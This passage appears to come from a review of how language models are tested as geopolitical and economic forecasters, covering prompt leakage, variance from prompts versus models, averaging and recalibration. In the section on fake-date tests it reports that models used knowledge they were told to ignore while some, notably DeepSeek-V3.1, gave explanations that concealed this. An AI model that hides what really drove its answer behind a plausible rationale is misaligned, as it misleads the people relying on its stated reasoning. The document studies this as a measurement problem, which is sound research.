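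Later news also seems to have got into the prompts. One question, dated 28 February, was whether Iran would retaliate for the strikes. Claude's published answer refers to Iranian missiles that had already hit American bases and to a new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, a change that the study's own timeline dates to 3 March. Claude gave retaliation a 95% chance, against 80% from GPT-5.4 and 85% from Gemini, whose answers show no such knowledge. Claude's training ended before the war, so the information almost certainly came from the articles in the prompt, which news sites may have updated without changing the original date, as they often do. Claude's higher forecast on this question is therefore not evidence of better foresight.

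### Telling a model to forget

Because waiting for events such as new wars is slow, many researchers test forecasting models on past events and tell them to use nothing they learned after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, devised a way to check whether models follow this instruction. They tested three open-weight Chinese models (Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1) on forecasts about the US economy, not geopolitics.

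A typical prompt gave the date as 15 May 2005 and listed the current interest rate, economic growth and inflation. It asked the model to forecast the interest rate a year later, using no knowledge of the world after May 2002 except those figures. A second prompt kept the figures and the 2002 limit but changed the date to 15 February 2030. A model that followed the instructions should give the same forecasts with either date. If its forecasts differ, it is probably using knowledge it was told to ignore.

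Eliseev and Seleznev did this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, drawing 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one for each. All three models failed for interest rates, inflation and growth. The differences were largest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, all three models gave lower forecasts when the prompt had the real date, mostly because they treated the figures as the start of a recession. Given the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth with the real date because they identified a recovery from COVID-19.

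The models' explanations didn't always reveal this. Kimi-K2's openly referred to events it was supposed to ignore. DeepSeek-V3.1's often didn't, and gave a plausible argument that such a low interest rate pointed to a recession. But when the same figures were dated 2030, its explanation was that inflation was the bigger danger.

The date could also affect a forecast for other reasons. For example, a model might associate 2030 with science fiction or with an economy that works differently. To check this, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the limit to August 2025, close to the models' release, and compared forecasts for various dates up to 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they had between the real and fake dates. Exceptions such as Qwen3's growth forecasts, which varied with the season, were too few to explain the overall result. A model might also have mistakenly treated the current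 date as the limit on its knowledge.

A second version of the test removes that ambiguity by setting the limit to the real date. The models failed this one too, although some of the difference is harmless, because a forecaster in May 2021 should know about the pandemic. Other cases were plainly wrong. For example, in a forecast dated August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the collapse in oil prices that came later that year.

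Even the harmless kind of difference makes tests on past events misleading. A model asked about 2021 can draw on many facts about that year that aren't in the prompt, such as government policies and medical reports, but for a question about next year it has only the articles supplied. It may therefore do better on old crises than on new ones, even if it never uses the outcome.

The fake-date test would be hard to apply to geopolitics. An interest rate of 3% could easily occur in 2030, but moving the Cuban missile crisis to that year would change the question. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) instead tells nine models to use only what was known before a given date, and tests them on 470 resolved Metaculus questions, including some on politics and geopolitics. If the instruction worked, the models should do equally well on events from before and after the end of their training data, but they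 did not. Some of the difference could come from one set of questions being easier, but the result agrees with the fake-date tests.

It is safest to test a model's political forecasts on events that happened after the model was released. The training cutoff that a developer announces is less reliable than the release date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish the cutoff to tell users when answers may be out of date, and that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past it. In a fast-moving crisis, an entire war can take place in those months.

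## Telling differences between models from differences between prompts

In Li and colleagues' study of the war with Iran, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were given the same articles, but GPT-5.4 put the chance of an American attack at 75% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put it at 90%. Both numbers come from one wording of the question, and another wording might have closed the gap or reversed it, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models' assessments differ. Model divergence, the difference between the forecasts that different models give for the same event, is evidence about the models only if it persists when the prompt changes.

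### Two models and three prompts

In a hypothetical example, two models forecast the chance of a coup in the same country under three prompts that should get the same answer.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Model B | 20% | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Average | 15% | 25% | 20% | 20% |

Model B's forecast is 10 points higher than model A's with prompts 1 and 2, but 20 points lower with prompt 3. An experimenter who used only one prompt would find a clear difference between the models, but its direction would depend on the prompt. The models' average forecasts across the three prompts are the same.

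An analysis of variance divides up this variation. The squared distances of the six forecasts from the overall average of 20% add up to

100 + 0 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 100 = 400.

The part due to the models is what would remain if every forecast equalled its model's average. Both averages are 20%, so this part is zero. The part due to the prompts is what would remain if every forecast equalled its prompt's average, which is

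2 × (5² + 5² + 0²) = 100.

The other 300 is the interaction, which arises because the prompts affect the two models' forecasts differently. It can be calculated directly by subtracting the model's average and the prompt's average from each forecast, then adding back the overall average of 20. This gives −5, −5 and +10 for model A and +5, +5 and −10 for model B, and the squares of these numbers add up to 300.

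An interaction can also be a side effect of the scale used to measure changes in the forecasts. Suppose a new prompt doubles the odds that each of two models assigns to an event. A forecast of 2% rises to 3.9%, while a forecast of 20% rises to 33.3%. The second change is much larger in percentage points, but the two are equal in log-odds. The interaction in the table is more serious because it reverses the order, which no change of scale can undo.

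### Repeated runs and more questions

If each number in the table comes from a single run, the interaction also includes sampling variation. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, chance would contribute 50 to the interaction on average and would produce 300 or more only about 0.2% of the time. With a standard deviation of 10 points, chance would produce 300 or more 22% of the time, and the table would be weak evidence of a real interaction. *Brittlebench* (2026), which splits up the variation in models' right and wrong answers, treats its estimate of the effect of prompts as an upper limit for a similar reason.

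With many questions, the full split is

forecast = overall average + question + model + prompt + question × model + question × prompt + model × prompt + question × model × prompt + sampling variation.

Here "×" marks an interaction. The model term measures whether a model gives higher probabilities than others across all questions. The question × model term measures differences that depend on the question, such as when a model gives higher probabilities than others for a war over Taiwan but lower ones for coups in the Sahel. Both kinds of difference persist across prompts, and the second is probably what most people mean when they ask whether two models disagree. The two terms that include both model and prompt measure differences that appear under one prompt and may vanish under another.

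Running the same prompt again doesn't reduce those prompt-specific differences. Suppose each model answers one question under P prompts, with R runs of each. If σ_I is the standard deviation of the prompt-specific differences and σ_S that of sampling variation, the error in the average gap between two models has a variance of

2 × (σ_I²/P + σ_S²/(P × R)).

With σ_I at 8 points and σ_S at 5 (invented numbers), 30 runs of one prompt leave an error of about 11 points. Three runs of each of ten prompts, also 30 in total, leave an error of about 4 points. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that averaging reduces only the error from things a researcher varies. If every run uses the same temperature or scoring method, the effect of that choice stays in the result.

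Some studies save effort by changing one thing at a time. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), which uses language models to study market volatility after the European Central Bank's press conferences, varies the sampling, the prompt and the model separately while holding the other two at a baseline. This method can't detect interactions, such as a change of prompt that affects two models differently. In the coup example, starting from model A with prompt 1, switching to prompt 3 adds 20 points and switching to model B adds 10. If these effects simply added together, model B with prompt 3 would give 40%, but it gives 10%.

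Schoenegger and colleagues' main analysis of 38 prompts estimates one average effect for each prompt and lets the language models differ only in their starting level. A prompt that helps one model and hurts another, as some did in Wilson's automatic search, could therefore appear to have no effect.

### Questions explain most of the variation in scores

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, calculated such a split for forecasting scores. Twelve configurations of forecasting systems each answered 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025 about five times. Half the questions came from markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series, including ACLED's conflict data. The score was the Brier index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where higher is better.

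| Source | Share of the variation in scores |
|---|---|
| Question | 62.2% |
| Configuration | 2.7% |
| Everything else | 35.1% |

Some questions, such as whether a sepsis vaccine will exist by next month, are easy for any system, while others, such as how share prices will move, are close to a coin toss. Surprising outcomes also lower every system's score. The 62% therefore describes the systems' performance rather than their forecasts. If every system gives a coup a 20% chance, the question adds nothing to the differences between models, but it still affects the variation in scores.

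The 2.7% share for configurations is small only because questions differ so much. It still means that a typical configuration's average was about 4 points from the overall average, which is more than the 2.4 points by which Murphy's own system beat Cassi AI's.

Murphy points out that "everything else" combines sampling variation with the interaction between configuration and question. Five runs per question would be enough to separate the two and show whether the systems are good at different questions or just noisy.

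Because scores depend so much on which questions are asked, researchers should compare systems on the same questions. Based on Murphy's figures, the standard error of the difference between two systems' scores is about 3.4 points if each answers a different set of 100 questions once, and about 2.0 points if both answer the same set.

Murphy also found that the effect of keeping a structured record clearly depended on the model. The main system makes the model keep this record as it searches, with its current probability, the evidence on each side and the open questions. Murphy ran three models with and without it.

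| Model | Brier index without record | Brier index with record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.2 | 70.8 |

GPT-5.4 came first without the record and last with it. Calculated as in the coup example, the record accounts for 49% of the variation in these six scores, the model for 7% and the interaction between them for 44%. GPT-5.4's one-point lead without the record could be chance, but the difference in how the models responded to the record probably isn't. The 95% confidence interval for the record's effect is 1.95 to 4.25 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −0.86 to 0.002 for GPT-5.4.

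The record also changed how much the forecasts varied between runs. On market questions, the standard deviation fell from about 9 points to 3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but rose slightly for GPT-5.4. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ. The record is part of a scaffold and changes more than the wording, so a paraphrase might have a smaller effect.

Other studies differ on how much the prompt matters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* found that o3 was better calibrated than other models when asked directly, but not when asked for a story. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) compared a default prompt with one that guided the model's reasoning and found no significant change in any model's Brier score. The paper concludes that the forecasts were largely stable. However, an unchanged average score can hide large shifts in individual forecasts, as the offer of a tip showed.

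### Trying every reasonable prompt

Social scientists face the same problem when they use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, by Crainic, Yee and Koh, proposes a method called prompt specification curve analysis. A researcher lists every defensible way to set up the experiment, runs many of them and checks how often the conclusion holds. A specification curve plots all the results in order of size, so readers can see whether the published one is typical.

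*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) covers 2,430 combinations of model, framing and question in an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift toward an irrelevant number seen beforehand. Depending on the combination, the models' answers moved away from the number, were unaffected by it, or moved toward it more than people's answers usually do. A researcher who ran only a few combinations could have published any of these results in good faith.

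Crainic and colleagues studied opinions, not forecasts. They asked six models three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies, a large US survey. They varied the model, the persona it had to adopt, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples. These choices allow 2,592 combinations, of which the study covers 600.

On gun control, the framing of the question explained 16.0% of the variation in answers, and the choice of model explained 6.5%. None of the other four choices explained more than the model did, so all six together explained at most about half of the variation. The rest presumably came from combinations of choices and from sampling variation. On the other two questions, the choice of model explained the most variation.

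The main conclusion still held, since the gap between the two parties' simulated supporters pointed the same way in 95%, 95% and 83% of the specifications. The size of the gap was less reliable. On the well-posed questions, it was roughly 1.7 to 2.2 times the gap among real respondents. Researchers often don't disclose the choices behind such results, so Crainic and colleagues also propose a Prompt Specification Reporting Standard. Forecasting studies could use one too, since many report a model's score from only one of the prompts they could have used.

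The shares depend heavily on which prompts a study includes. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) placed models on four political scales, one of them about diplomacy, under system prompts with different framings. The framing explained 88% to 96% of the variation and the model less than 3%. The interaction between framing and model, reported for two of the scales, was three to seven times as large as the effect of the model. This doesn't contradict the 16% for gun control, because system prompts that push a model towards a political position naturally move it more than a rephrased survey question does. Whether prompts matter more than models therefore depends on which prompts and models are compared.

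### Differences that remain under the same prompt

Models would give different forecasts even if every researcher used the same prompt, because their developers trained them differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. Its data were exam questions and ratings of job applicants, not forecasts.

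When a model's training data end also matters. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked four Claude models and two older Qwen models about 3,000 Polymarket events, giving them only the question. Different models' errors had an average correlation of 0.42 for events up to the end of 2024 and 0.62 for events from July 2025 on. One likely reason is that the models remember different things about older events but all give similar cautious answers on newer ones. Comparisons on old events may therefore exaggerate how much models will differ on new ones.

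Three of the four Claude models may have been trained on some of the outcomes in the newer set, though. The set starts at the end of June 2025, and according to the study, those models' training data runs past that date, in one case to January 2026.

On the 34 geopolitical questions in the newer set, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, with a Brier score of 0.229 against 0.102, although its training data end five months later. It also did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, which scored 0.149. Across all topics the two Opus models were close, at 0.192 for Opus 4.6 and 0.183 for Opus 4.1. A few surprising outcomes could explain the gap on geopolitics, since there are so few questions and several may concern the same conflict. Opus 4.6 may also handle bare questions differently, but testing this would require a second prompt.

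The scoring rule that developers use in training is another possible cause. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, including geopolitical ones such as whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire by a certain date. Each copy wrote eight forecasts per question, and the training made those that scored above the average of the eight more likely. Only the scoring rule differed between the copies.

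All five rules are proper, but they differ in how strongly they reward a given improvement. If an event happens, raising the forecast from 1% to 10% improves the Brier score by 0.17 and the log score by 2.3. Raising it from 50% to 60% improves them by 0.09 and 0.18. The first improvement is worth about twice the second under the Brier score but nearly 13 times as much under the log score. Training with the log score therefore penalizes very low forecasts much more heavily when the event happens.

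The table shows results on 965 other questions, with the same prompt for every copy. The calibration error is the average gap between forecasts and how often the events happened. Beta(2,8) is a scoring rule that puts most weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) is one that puts most weight on probabilities near 50%.

| Trained with | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Average length of answer, in tokens |
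|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.165 | −0.513 | 4.3 points | 454 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | −0.519 | 5.7 points | 1,089 |
| Spherical score | 0.168 | −0.527 | 5.4 points | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 4.5 points | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 9.5 points | 2,692 |
| No extra training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 11.0 points | 663 |

The copies trained with the log and Brier scores were almost equally accurate, but for different reasons. In a statistical model, more of the Brier copy's gain came from information, meaning forecasts that better tracked which events would happen, while more of the log copy's gain came from reducing noise, the scatter in forecasts unrelated to the outcome. The same prompt could therefore get a steadier answer from one copy than from the other.

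Turtel and colleagues trained most of the copies only once, so luck in training may explain some of the differences. When they repeated the training for the log and Brier scores, the contrast between information and noise remained. Answer length also varied sevenfold between copies, so some reasoned far more than others. The study shows that the scoring rule can make otherwise identical models differ, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between commercial models comes from the scoring rule.

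### Four models vote at the United Nations

The largest recorded differences between models on geopolitical questions are in their stated preferences, not their forecasts. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, gave four models the text of 5,555 contested resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025. The prompt told them not to represent any country and to answer with one word, "support", "abstain" or "oppose". The last column covers the 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported them.

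| Model | Supported | Supported when the US opposed and China and Russia supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.5% | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 37.8% | 36.1% |

All four models received the same prompt, so the gap of almost 60 points between GPT-5 and DeepSeek is a real difference in how they respond to it, though it may not be a lasting difference in their politics. Chupilkin collected one answer per resolution with one English prompt, and warns that other instructions or another language could change the votes.

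There is weak evidence that the models would rank differently under another prompt. In Chupilkin's separate experiment with customs and cyber policies, DeepSeek gave the highest average ratings of the four models when the prompt asked only for a score, regardless of who backed the policy. In the experiment discussed here, the same four models were tested and DeepSeek was by far the least supportive. The two experiments used very different texts, so the answer format may not be the reason, but DeepSeek's rank in one did not predict its rank in the other.

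Unlike a forecast, a model's vote also has no outcome to check it against. All four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which passed by 187 votes to 2, with the United States against. A good forecast made beforehand would have given a low probability that the United States would vote for it, whatever the models thought of the text. Two models can vote in opposite ways and still agree on how every country will vote.

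Having only three answer options can also magnify small differences between models, because a model that only slightly favours a resolution may still vote for it every time. A model that gives a probability doesn't have to pick one option, so models may well differ less in their forecasts than in their votes.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have measured how much models' geopolitical forecasts differ from one another across several prompts or answer formats, with enough repeated runs to average out sampling variation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested three models on 568 Metaculus questions, some of them geopolitical, but used only one standard prompt.

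The closest study is *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), which tested two models with two prompts on 660 questions about 22 countries. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o answered Yes or No to whether deaths in armed conflict would rise above 130% of their recent level over a 30-day period. One prompt contained only the country and the period, and the other added three months of event counts. The table shows how often each model answered Yes to the short prompt, calculated from the published results.

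| Countries | Llama | GPT-4o | Deaths actually rose that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with the least English-language news per conflict event, such as Myanmar | 100% | 69% | 25% |
| 11 in between | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| 4 with the most, such as Israel | 29% | 0% | 4% |

Nemkova concludes that the models fail in different ways and sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. But a model given only a country's name and a date has little besides such categories to base a forecast on. The table also suggests that the models differ less than their Yes or No answers imply. Both rank the three groups in the same order, and Llama answers Yes 25 to 31 percentage points more often in each. The models may assign similar probabilities but have different thresholds for answering Yes. Asking for probabilities could have settled this.

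Adding the event counts made both models less accurate overall, and Llama remained more accurate than GPT-4o. This drop in accuracy doesn't measure prompt sensitivity, because the longer prompt contained new information. Nemkova also ran each prompt only once.

A study to fill this gap could start with about 100 unresolved geopolitical questions on many separate conflicts and elections. Researchers would give eight models the same resolution criteria and news summary, and ask each question in ten wordings, with five runs per wording, each in a new session. That would produce 40,000 answers, about a ninth as many as Andrews and Sarkar collected on stock returns. The wordings would have to keep the event, the information and the answer format the same. A second round could repeat the study with another answer format, such as odds.

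Several studies on other subjects have used parts of this design. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models' decisions about nuclear weapons with repeated runs, shuffled answers and different framing sentences. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) compares how much answers to the same question vary over ten runs, over 30 prompts and between models. It also treats refusals as missing data, so that a model that keeps refusing doesn't appear perfectly stable.

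The second format is worth the extra work because even when many models give similar results in one format, the same models may give different results in another. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested models on each country's vocabulary. Within one format, many models did well or badly on the same countries. But for most models, results on yes/no questions barely correlated with results on multiple-choice questions.

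The researchers wouldn't have to wait for the events, since the split needs only the forecasts. They should calculate it in log-odds as well as percentages, so that differences between small risks count. The most useful result would be the share of the variation between models, on a given event, that would last across prompts:

σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ_I²/P + σ_S²/(P × R)).

Here σ_D is the standard deviation of the lasting differences, and the other symbols are as defined before. If σ_D is 6 points, σ_I is 8 and σ_S is 5 (again, invented values), the share is 29% with one run of one prompt and 83% with three runs of each of ten prompts. Existing comparisons of models' geopolitical forecasts would mostly remain valid if the real share for a single prompt were near 80%, but if it were near 30%, most of the disagreement they report could disappear when someone rewords the question.

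## Averaging, recalibrating and combining forecasts

Running an experiment with 40,000 answers is impractical when someone needs a forecast of a coup this week, so most forecasting systems collect a handful of answers and correct them afterwards. They average the answers, adjust the result with a formula fitted to past questions, or combine it with a forecast from another source. These corrections often improve scores, but each removes only certain errors, and one that works with one format can make forecasts worse with another.

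### Two ways to average

Suppose a model gives a coup a 5% chance in one run and a 20% chance in the next. The plain average is 12.5%. The alternative is to average the log-odds:

ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944 and ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386,

which average to −2.165, and 1/(1 + e^2.165) = 10.3%.

The two methods differ more for rarer events. Answers of 0.1% and 10% average to about 5% as probabilities but only about 1% in log-odds. The plain average depends mostly on the higher number, while the log-odds average also reflects how close the lower one is to zero. A single answer of 0% makes the log-odds average 0% regardless of the other answers, so a program has to set a minimum above zero for each answer before averaging.

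Plain averaging and log-odds averaging score almost the same. Murphy found a small advantage for log-odds when averaging runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro on ForecastBench. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) got a slightly better score from the plain average (0.1076, against 0.1085 for log-odds) after applying the same further adjustment to both. But an insurer pricing the risk of a coup would charge five times as much under one method as under the other.

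### What averaging over runs removes

For any set of answers p₁ to p_K with mean m, and an outcome o of 1 or 0,

average of (pₖ − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (pₖ − m)².

The last term is the spread of the answers. For answers of 5% and 20%, it is 0.075² = 0.0056. The plain average therefore beats a run picked at random by 0.0056 in Brier score on average, whether or not the coup happens. It may still do worse than the better of the two runs, but nobody knows in advance which one that is.

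The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, relies heavily on averaging. Ten agents, all running OpenAI's o3, search the news separately and each make a forecast. A "supervisor" model then looks for disagreements between the forecasts, runs its own searches to settle them, and replaces the average only if it is highly confident in its correction. The table shows results on 498 ForecastBench questions on many subjects, with no separate figures for geopolitics.

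| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Supervisor picks the best of ten runs | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads ten runs and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten runs | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten runs, then recalibrated | 0.1076 |

The difference in score between a single run and the mean of ten implies that answers to the same question had a standard deviation of about 7 points. (Elsewhere Alur and colleagues give a single-run score of 0.1199, which would imply about 8.) By the same formula, running the system a thousand times instead of ten would improve the score by only about 0.0005. The rest of the score comes from error that all the runs share and from the unpredictability of the events.

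A model asked to combine forecasts can do worse than a plain mean. Alur and colleagues' supervisor model did so when it worked without searches, and they noticed that it gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. In Murphy's preliminary tests, a supervisor modelled on theirs also did worse than the mean, although it could search.

### Wordings and models that err in the same direction

Averaging over prompts works in the same way, but it reduces only the part of the error that differs between prompts. Suppose the right forecast is 10%. If three wordings give 6%, 10% and 14%, their average is correct. If all three include advice to favour the status quo and give 5%, 6% and 7%, the average is 6%, and adding thirty more prompts with the same advice would not correct it. The prompts should therefore differ in features that might bias a forecast, for instance by including a negated version of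 the question and leaving the status quo advice out of half of them. Even then the errors may not cancel. As calculated earlier, averaging GPT-5.1's forecasts with those implied by its answers to the negated questions would not have improved its accuracy.

Different models seem a better source of variety, but their errors can be similar as well. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* isn't about world events but about rough numerical estimates, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) draws on a standard formula that applies to both. If n forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average is as good as that of

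n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on its 568 Metaculus questions. At that level, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of models could be worth more than 1.3. Among people, the paper puts the usual correlation at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters and a very large crowd is worth 5.

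These figures make the models look more alike in their mistakes than they are. If a coup with a true probability of 10% happens, every good forecaster is wrong by about 90 points in the same direction. The errors of two forecasters who always gave the true probability would have a correlation of 1, because they would be identical. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human range comes from earlier research on different questions.

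Still, mixing models seems worthwhile. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) used yes/no questions from Metaculus's spring 2025 bot tournament to find the best way to divide a fixed number of forecasts among models. With five forecasts per question, the best choice was to split them among GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and a specially trained version of GPT-OSS-120B. Using the most accurate model for all five was never best. The gain may shrink as models improve, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes on exam questions and job applications.

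### Platt scaling

Averaging can't correct a model that is always too cautious. Recalibration can, if the caution follows a regular pattern. The usual method, Platt scaling, is a linear adjustment of the log-odds. It turns a forecast p into a new forecast q:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = a × ln(p/(1 − p)) + b.

Setting a above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and setting b below 0 lowers all of them. Researchers normally fit both numbers to past forecasts whose outcomes are known. To avoid tailoring them to one benchmark, Alur and colleagues instead took a = √3 from a theoretical paper on combining experts and set b to 0. In the coup example, the average forecast of 12.5% has log-odds of −1.946. Multiplying by √3 gives −3.370, which converts back to a forecast of 3.3%.

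This step improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, the largest single gain after averaging. The full system with its supervisor has the same reported score, so it is unclear whether the supervisor still improves the forecasts once they have been rescaled.

Alur and colleagues think models hedge because of how developers train them. In one of their examples, o3 worked out a chance of over 99% that a 14-year-old swimming record would survive the following weeks, then answered 97% to allow for the unexpected. Training can't be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same questions also scored best after stretching, with an a of 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. Combining forecasts can itself produce excessive caution. If two analysts each have different evidence that a coup is unlikely, someone who knew everything they know should give it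 a lower probability than either analyst does, but the average of their forecasts can't be lower than both.

Recalibration changes how extreme the forecasts are but not their order. If a model gives a coup a higher probability in country A than in country B, it will still do so afterwards, even if that ranking is wrong. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which used questions about scientific evidence, Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, a large gain, but hardly changed how well their forecasts separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

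This recalibration also worsens the score when an unlikely event happens. If the coup happens, the log score is −2.1 for the original 12.5% forecast and −3.4 for the recalibrated 3.3%.

### Why a correction may not carry over

A correction fitted under one format can be badly wrong under another. Suppose a model hedges so much when asked for percentages that its log-odds are half what they should be. It answers 12.5% when the right forecast is 2%. Fitting the formula to its past forecasts would give a = 2, which turns 12.5% back into 2%. If the model is then asked for odds and answers "1 in 50" without hedging, the same correction turns a correct 2% into 0.04%, or about 1 in 2,400.

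The effect of the correction also depends on how the question is worded. With a = 1 and b = −0.5, a forecast of 20% falls to 13%. If the user asks whether the event will *not* happen and the model answers 80%, the correction lowers that to 71%, which implies a 29% chance that the event will happen. When a question has several options, the corrected forecasts may not add up to 100%. For example, multiplying the log-odds by √3 turns forecasts of 30%, 30% and 40% into 19%, 19% and 33%, which add up to only 71%. Scaling these up to total 100% gives 27%, 27% and 47% (with rounding), close to the original forecasts.

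No published study seems to have tested whether a correction still works when only the question format changes, but several show that a correction can help less, or even do harm, outside the setting it was developed in. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to a different benchmark, the score on their 498 questions was 0.1104, which was better than with no correction but worse than the 0.1071 they got by fitting it to other questions from the same set. Yuan and colleagues, some of them from the same lab, later applied the √3 adjustment to GPT-5.1 with web search. The Brier score got 1.7% worse, and probabilities that should have added up to 100% missed that total by 28% more than before. For example, if a model gives an event 60% and its negation 50%, the adjustment raises the first to 67% and leaves the second at 50%, so the total goes from 110% to 117%.

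Murphy found no clear gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier index by 1.5 points when the prompt left out the crowd's forecast, but by only 0.7 when the prompt included it. This is the closest to direct evidence on format, because the same model needed different amounts of correction depending on what the prompt contained.

Recalibration worked better for Metaculus's tournament bots. It improved the Brier score of their forecasts from the first half of 2025 by 0.016 on yes/no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were statistically significant. The gain on yes/no questions is equal to most of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters on ForecastBench that autumn. The difference between the two gains is another reason to fit a separate correction for each type of question.

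Fitting a correction may not take much data. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that 50 examples were enough to improve calibration substantially, although the corrections carried over unevenly between sets of questions and between models. The examples were mathematics questions, whose answers are available immediately. Fifty resolved questions about coups could take years to collect, and if only two or three of the coups happened, the fit would depend almost entirely on those.

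### A correction that reads the question

Platt scaling adjusts every 20% forecast in the same way, whether the question is about a ceasefire or an election. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, which can adjust them differently. It uses a small language model, with a billion parameters, that takes the question and another model's stated forecast as input. The output is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of the event's probability, with two parameters, α and β. The distribution's mean, α/(α + β), is the new forecast, and its width measures the calibrator's uncertainty.

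A model can't learn how wide the curve should be from outcomes alone. A curve with α = 3 and β = 2 and one with α = 30 and β = 20 both have a mean of 60%, so they get the same score whatever the outcome, although their standard deviations are 20 and 7 points. Dai and colleagues therefore also trained the calibrator to match human forecasts. They trained it on 7,824 questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and tested it on 1,614 later ones, leaving out sport, weather and cryptocurrencies. It was generally more accurate and better calibrated than standard methods such as Platt scaling. It also improved forecasts on Kalshi, a prediction market not used in training.

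The width is harder to interpret than the mean. For Metaculus it reflects how much forecasters disagreed, but for Polymarket it reflects how much the price moved while the market was open. A price that climbs from 10% to 90% as troops gather on a border looks like deep disagreement, even if traders agreed every day. The calibrator also receives only the number, not the prompt that produced it, so it cannot distinguish a hedged 12.5% from an unhedged one.

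### Adding a model to an existing forecast

Often a market or a group of experts has already made a forecast, and the useful question is how much a model can add to it. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combine an outside forecast g with a model's forecast f:

g + λ(f − g).

If a market gives 70%, the model gives 55% and λ is 0.2, the combined forecast is 67%. The best λ depends on whether the model's disagreements with the market have tended to point towards the outcome:

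λ = −E[(f − g)(g − o)] / E[(f − g)²],

where E stands for the average over past questions. A model can be worse than the market overall and still earn a positive λ.

Their method, competence-gated pooling, fits such weights to resolved questions. It fits separate weights for each source of outside forecasts, such as Polymarket or the conflict database ACLED, but not for each subject, so the weights can't reflect that a model is good on elections and bad on wars. When a source has few resolved questions, its weights come mostly from the fit to all sources together. Its own record counts for half once it has 50 resolved questions.

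Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions about real events, using two sizes of GPT-OSS and two Llama models without access to news. The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, worse than the 0.0757 of the recalibrated outside forecasts. Combining them gave 0.0732, which was 3.35% better than the outside forecasts alone (95% confidence interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The gain was similar on a separate, later set of 1,173 questions, but too uncertain to rule out zero. The same was true of the 72 ACLED questions, the only group entirely about conflict.

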